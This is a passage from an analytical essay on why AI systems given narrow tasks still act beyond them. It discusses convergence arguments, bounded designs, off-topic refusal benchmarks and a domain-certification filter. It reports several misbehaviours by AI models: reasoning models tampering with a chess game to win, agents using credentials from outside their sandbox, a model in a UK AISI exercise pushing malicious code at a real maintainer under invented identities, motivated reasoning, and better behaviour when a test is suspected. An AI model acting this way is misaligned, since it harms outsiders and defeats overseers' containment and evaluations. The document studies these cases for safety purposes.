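Gallow then tests the thesis by assuming that an agent's desires are random. Each complete way the world could go gets an independent random value, with the same average and equal chances of being above or below it by any given amount. For any two acts in a single decision, the agent is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second, because reflecting all the values about the average gives an equally probable set of desires that reverses the agent's preference.

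In sequences of decisions, however, Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that having more options later tends to be attractive. Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If its desires are random and favour no prize in advance, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times out of ten. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present desires.

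Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. An agent may even prefer a round of Russian roulette to a safe option if the safe option ends the game and surviving the round brings more choices. Gallow also notes that formal work on convergence, including that of Turner and colleagues, often describes outcomes without including the acts that caused them. This leaves out agents that care about the act itself, such as one that would rather keep calculating digits of π than stop to seize more computers.

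Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but says the idea may predict little because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support the case for catastrophe.

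These disputes are about agents whose goals nobody knows. Designers who know a system's goal and options can compare those options directly, as in the chess example, instead of averaging over hypothetical goals. If they don't know the goal and the interface is wide, even a modest bias towards keeping options open is a reason for caution. Gallow also grants that an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than anything else, which would make random desires a poor model of training.

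### General ability with a limited goal

If a system with a narrow goal can still use wide means, one remedy is to limit the goal so that those means bring no benefit. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from many separate services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service might need extensive knowledge of the world, but its task would end when it delivered the translation. A chess service with one minute and a fixed amount of computing power could have the knowledge to rent servers, but renting them would not improve its score if the score reflected only how well it used its allowance.

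The bounds must be actual limits on the system's objective and interface, and calling it a service does not create them. Bounded tasks can also cause harm together, as when Knight Capital's program sent four million orders, each a small task that finished quickly.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives a mathematical design for a generally intelligent agent with a short-term objective. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent displays a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and the agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward within that episode.

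The agent receives all the reward it is trying to get before anything it has written can affect the outside world. In the chess example, renting a server outside the room would not change the agent's chance of winning, so it would not rent one if doing so had even a slight disadvantage.

The agent learns by occasionally letting a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance of consulting the mentor falls towards zero. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are both among the hypotheses the agent starts with. That requires so many hypotheses, including simulations of the entire world, that nobody could run the agent.

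The safety result needs a further assumption, because the agent acts on what it believes about its rewards. It might adopt a false model that fits its past experience as well as the true one but in which events outside the room affect its reward. The design therefore favours models that use little memory, and the proof assumes that models that predict accurately but contain this mistake need more memory than the true one. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) tested this assumption empirically in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. If it holds, and the preference for small models is strong enough, the agent will probably come to believe, correctly, that changing the outside world has no effect on its reward. This result covers only the agent's eventual beliefs, so it gives no guarantee about early episodes.

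This agent still isn't strictly confined. Its limited objective removes an incentive to affect the world outside the room, but it can print any text up to the length limit, so the operator may still leave the room with a dangerous idea. If somebody replaced the objective with a random one, only the room and the limit on text would still restrict the agent.

### Solutions that the user did not foresee

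Another proposal is to build a tool that has no goals in the world and only searches for answers to its users' questions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways this could go wrong. A powerful search may return a solution that meets the user's stated criterion in a way the user never intended, as happened with the evolved circuits that picked up radio signals. Or a search that can plan its own work may find that more computing power would help it reach a better solution. The second danger is the same as in the chess example, and the same three conditions apply.

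The first danger can arise even if the tool only recommends plans. Suppose a chess player asks for the plan most likely to avoid defeat in next month's tournament. A tool that searches only through opening moves might return an unfamiliar opening. One that searches through everything a person could do might recommend not entering, or making the other players ill. Both of those recommendations meet the criterion, because the player left out requirements that seemed too obvious to mention.

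A better search makes this problem worse if the criterion stays the same, because it finds more of the strange plans that score well. The results can also be harder to check. Anyone with the rulebook can tell whether a surprising chess move is legal, but to check a hundred-page plan for running a company, the user has to work out what would happen if people followed it.

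## General-purpose models given narrow tasks

A clinic that wants a program to book appointments no longer has to build one for that job alone. It can give a general-purpose language model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. It can also train the model a little further on the task. Either way, the clinic specifies a narrow task domain for a system whose behaviour set remains very wide.

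AlphaZero plays legal chess even with random weights, but a language model with random weights produces gibberish whatever the prompt. A trained model can follow its prompt only because training taught it to follow instructions, and the same training taught it to answer questions on thousands of other subjects.

The clinic's program can produce almost any text, so it is not confined to its task domain. The clinic can still find out how often the program leaves that domain, and in what circumstances.

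### Answering questions about something else

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 assistants of this kind, including a medical scheduler, a bank helper and a human-resources helper. Each system prompt described the assistant's role, what it should and should not do, and what to reply when a request was out of scope.

Every assistant received 50 questions that belonged to its job. It also received 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from an existing test collection, on subjects such as mathematics, which it was supposed to refuse. Finally, it received the same off-topic questions in disguise. Another language model had rewritten them to look like part of the job without changing the answer. These are some of the results in English:

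| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
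| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The main comparison covered twelve models whose weights anyone can download. On average, they refused about 70% of the plain off-topic questions but only 26% of the disguised ones.

Llama-3.1 left its domain most often, yet it was one of the easiest models to predict because it answered 98% of the disguised questions. GPT-5 stayed in its domain far more often but was much harder to predict, because it refused nearly two-thirds of these questions and answered the rest.

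One failure also made others more likely. As the human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 68.9% of disguised ones. After it had answered one disguised question, those rates fell to 53.0% and 2.8% for the next question in the conversation. The earlier calculation assumed that repeated runs were independent, so it would badly underestimate the number of off-topic replies in such a conversation.

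Lei and colleagues tested seven Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, five refused fewer plain off-topic questions, but the 30-billion-parameter model refused 93% of disguised questions, compared with 24% with reasoning off. The paper concludes that reasoning makes models worse at refusing, probably because a model can reason its way into accepting a disguised request, but these results are more mixed than that.

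Lei and colleagues greatly changed some models' behaviour by adding a sentence after each user's message that told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions instead of 4%, and still accepted 98% of the questions it was supposed to answer. But Gemma-3 (27B) accepted 37% of on-topic questions, down from 74%. The added sentence didn't change either model's weights, so both could still produce any output they could before, given some other prompt.

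The test has limits. Ordinary customers seldom ask a medical scheduler disguised exam questions, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a real assistant would leave its subject. The off-topic answers were harmless, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, although the best of them already refused more than 95% of both kinds of question. But Lei and colleagues found another way to rewrite a request that made even leading models answer a coding question outside their assigned job. A high score on a fixed list of questions therefore doesn't show how a model will handle questions written later.

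### A limit that no prompt can change

One way to cover future prompts is to put a second program between the model and the user. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that gives a mathematical limit on how likely a model is to produce any particular off-topic reply, whatever the user types.

The method uses two models. The large one, L, is a general language model that reads the user's prompt, x, and proposes a reply, y. The small one, G, is a "guide" trained from scratch on nothing but text from the task domain. It never sees the prompt. It only calculates how probable the reply would be as a piece of text from that domain. The filter accepts a reply of N tokens if

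log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k is a setting that the developer chooses. In other words, the large model may find the reply more probable than the guide does, but only by a factor of 2ᵏ per token. If the filter rejects the reply, the large model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

Suppose that y is a plan for tax fraud and the job is answering medical questions. On any one try, the system can output y only if the large model proposes it and the filter accepts it. If the filter accepts it, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the chance of y coming out on that try can't be higher than this. With T tries, the chance is at most T times as large. Writing M for the whole system, this gives

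M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

Suppose the guide gives the tokens of a 20-token reply an average probability of one in 10,000. With k = 5 and a single try, the limit is (32 / 10,000)²⁰, or about one in 10⁵⁰. If the guide gives each token of a normal medical answer a probability of one in 20, the formula gives a number above one, so it places no limit on that answer, as the developer wants.

The right-hand side of the formula contains neither the prompt nor the large model, so the limit holds for every prompt. It would also hold if the large model's weights were random, just as AlphaZero's legal-move mask would. The guide's training still matters, because a guide that assigned tax fraud a high probability would let it through.

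Emde and colleagues tried this on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples. In all three cases, the limit was below one in 10¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic samples. With only 184 million parameters against the large model's 8 billion, the medical guide would have been much worse at the job on its own, but it could tell medical text from other text.

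The filter also blocks some good answers. The large model scored 73.4% on a set of medical research questions. Emde and colleagues rescored it, counting a question only if the model got it right and the filter would also have accepted the correct answer written out in full. With a limit of one in 10⁵ for every off-topic reply in their test set, the score was 66.7%. With a limit of one in 10¹⁰, it was 47.7%, so the filter blocked the correct answers to about a third of the questions the model had got right.

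These limits apply to single replies, and there are a great many possible off-topic replies. Emde and colleagues imagine a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, and they suggest a limit of about one in 10⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so a particular reply at that limit would appear about once every three years. But if a thousand different replies were each at the limit, the service would give about 315 off-topic replies a year on average. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the limits for all off-topic replies is impractical, because there are too many and nobody can list them precisely, so they check the limit on a finite sample.

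The guide doesn't receive the prompt, which causes another problem. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often to file a tax return. A tax assistant might give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower, and the filter could accept it. Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the subject of the question in its replies, so that the guide's input would include the word "shower".

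The system is still not confined, because its off-topic replies still have a small probability. This may well be good enough for a medical assistant. The method suits jobs in which acceptable replies resemble one another and unacceptable ones look different. But an agent that operates a computer needs a large range of commands even for its proper work, and a damaging command may look like a useful one.

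### Winning at chess by other means

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI systems, gave language models access to a computer and told them to win a chess game against a strong engine. Reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they act, often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this without encouragement. Older models such as GPT-4o did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

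The opposing chess engine could not have done the same, however badly it was losing, because it could only choose among legal moves. The language models were worse at chess, but they could also issue commands that affected the game, and they had learned enough about computers to connect those commands with winning. These are the first two of the three conditions for leaving the board in the previous section's example about computing power.

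Researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated goal in a way its author did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in reasoning models from all the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning that trains models to reason made it substantially more common, as did letting a model reason longer on each task. The usual ways of discouraging it while a model is running reduced it but did not remove it.

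The effect of longer reasoning is hard to explain if these departures are accidents, because a model that left its domain at random should do so less often when it has more time to check its work. But a model that searches for any way to satisfy the stated goal will find more ways if it searches for longer. On most of the test tasks, at least one model seldom cheated, so the tasks themselves did not force models to cheat.

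The source of this tendency is less clear. The companies' training may have rewarded similar exploits, which the models then repeated in new settings. Or training a model to reason may encourage a general style of problem-solving that includes such exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* could not distinguish between these explanations because its researchers had no access to the companies' training tasks, and most of the models provided only summaries of their reasoning or none.

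### Narrow training with wide results

Developers who don't want to rely on a prompt can train a general model further on examples of the job. This can make the model better at the job, but it can also change how it behaves outside that job.

In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, some of the models also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

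A language model uses the same weights for code, medical advice and conversation, so training that changes its behaviour in one area can change it in the others, and its interface allows any text as output. Bad training could make AlphaZero play worse, but it would still only play chess.

Someone who knew only the training examples would have had little reason to expect those answers. Later work suggests that they are partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some test questions badly and others normally. Before the narrow training, they recorded the original model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it reads a prompt) for each test question. These activations helped to predict how well aligned the answers would be after the training.

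Zhang and colleagues also found that the narrow training shifted the activations for the training prompts and for the unrelated test questions in overlapping directions, which helps explain how training on code can affect answers about other subjects. For one narrow task, they varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and they found no strong example. Other tasks may turn out differently.

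### Resources outside the sandbox

AI companies often test agents in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox to see whether its models would use the gap. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which are both later models.

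All three models had a way out of the sandbox, so the large difference in their rates comes from how they behave when they have one. Without the gap, all three rates would have been zero. If the later models' rate of about 3% applied to a company's own tasks, and those tasks were independent, the chance of at least one departure in a hundred tasks would be 96%. The rate probably doesn't apply directly, since few companies deliberately weaken their sandboxes.

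The low rate for Mythos 5.2 is also hard to interpret. Pogorelec adds that the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which according to Anthropic makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves well partly because a situation looks like a test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour in other situations.

A model's weights only partly determine its behaviour set, so two systems with identical weights can have different behaviour sets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

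### A test that reached real people

The most serious case so far happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. Each model had to break into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on so the models could download tools, and had turned off the filters that normally block help with hacking.

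In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

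UK AISI stresses that no model broke out of its sandbox. The internet connection was part of the action interface, so these incidents were outside effects, like Knight Capital's four million trades. Unlike Knight's program, Mythos 5 modelled the people it was dealing with and used that to choose what to write to them.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the permitted scope, though it wasn't. Nobody had explicitly told the model to leave outsiders alone. But AISI notes that the model also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

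Other Claude models and other companies' models have been involved in similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems. In each, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the open internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, most of them from other kinds of work, and found no further incident as severe.

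All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same partner, partly because those exercises had the faulty connection. The task also contributed, since a model told to break into computers is already looking for ways to do so.

### Replaying the incident

AISI then replayed the incident to find out whether it was a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, gave the model a summary of its own earlier work and let it continue. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so nothing reached the outside world.

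They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, or that the internet was real. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued in all 25 runs, meaning that it carried out, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. When they also added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

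Mythos 5's answers to direct questions changed much sooner than its actions. After about four additions on average, it answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with the same information, it continued. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap. The gap depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly showed the gap.

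Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. It also sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

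All these bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Random errors would have supported both conclusions. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. This explanation is tentative because they had no access to the details of that training. Anthropic found much the same in its four incidents, and described one of the two recurring problems as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

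To see how far the behaviour extended, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, running most models several times on each. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
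| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The two zeros may have different causes. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning was mostly about an attack being harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, as was the reasoning of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they stopped. If GPT-5.5 stayed in its domain because leaving looked too difficult, it might leave when leaving is easier, or a more capable successor might leave in the same situation.

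Some of the other rates are uncertain too. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated, so the model might act differently in a real exercise. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The later Claude models did so much more often, and the researchers can't tell whether those models were better behaved or better at recognising such tests. All the scenarios were cybersecurity exercises, so the rates may not apply to other work.

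### Random slips or directed departures

Chance played a part in the original incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Someone who knew that rate would have had about 0.74 bits of uncertainty before a run about whether the model would take such actions. Small differences early in a run may have led the model towards the maintainer in some runs but not others.

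Once the model reached the maintainer, it behaved very consistently. With all 16 pieces of information, all 25 replays went the same way, so an observer who had seen them could have predicted the next one with near certainty. With an added instruction not to attack, only three of 25 runs continued, so the model behaved better but was less predictable, with about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about whether a run would continue.

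Anyone who treated variability as a warning sign would therefore have worried more about the prohibited version than about the one that attacked every time. The same mistake would make GPT-5 look worse than Llama-3.1 on disguised questions.

UK AISI had given earlier models internet access and judged the risk acceptable. It says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities improved. The extent and severity of what Mythos 5 did went beyond what AISI staff had anticipated. They should have questioned which behaviours were possible, which they could have examined by listing what a model with an internet connection could reach, without predicting what any model would do there.

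AISI now plans finer controls on which parts of the internet a model can use in these exercises, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It writes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". A rule that blocked every route to outside software projects would have stopped the attack on the maintainer, whether the model found that attack by chance or by search.
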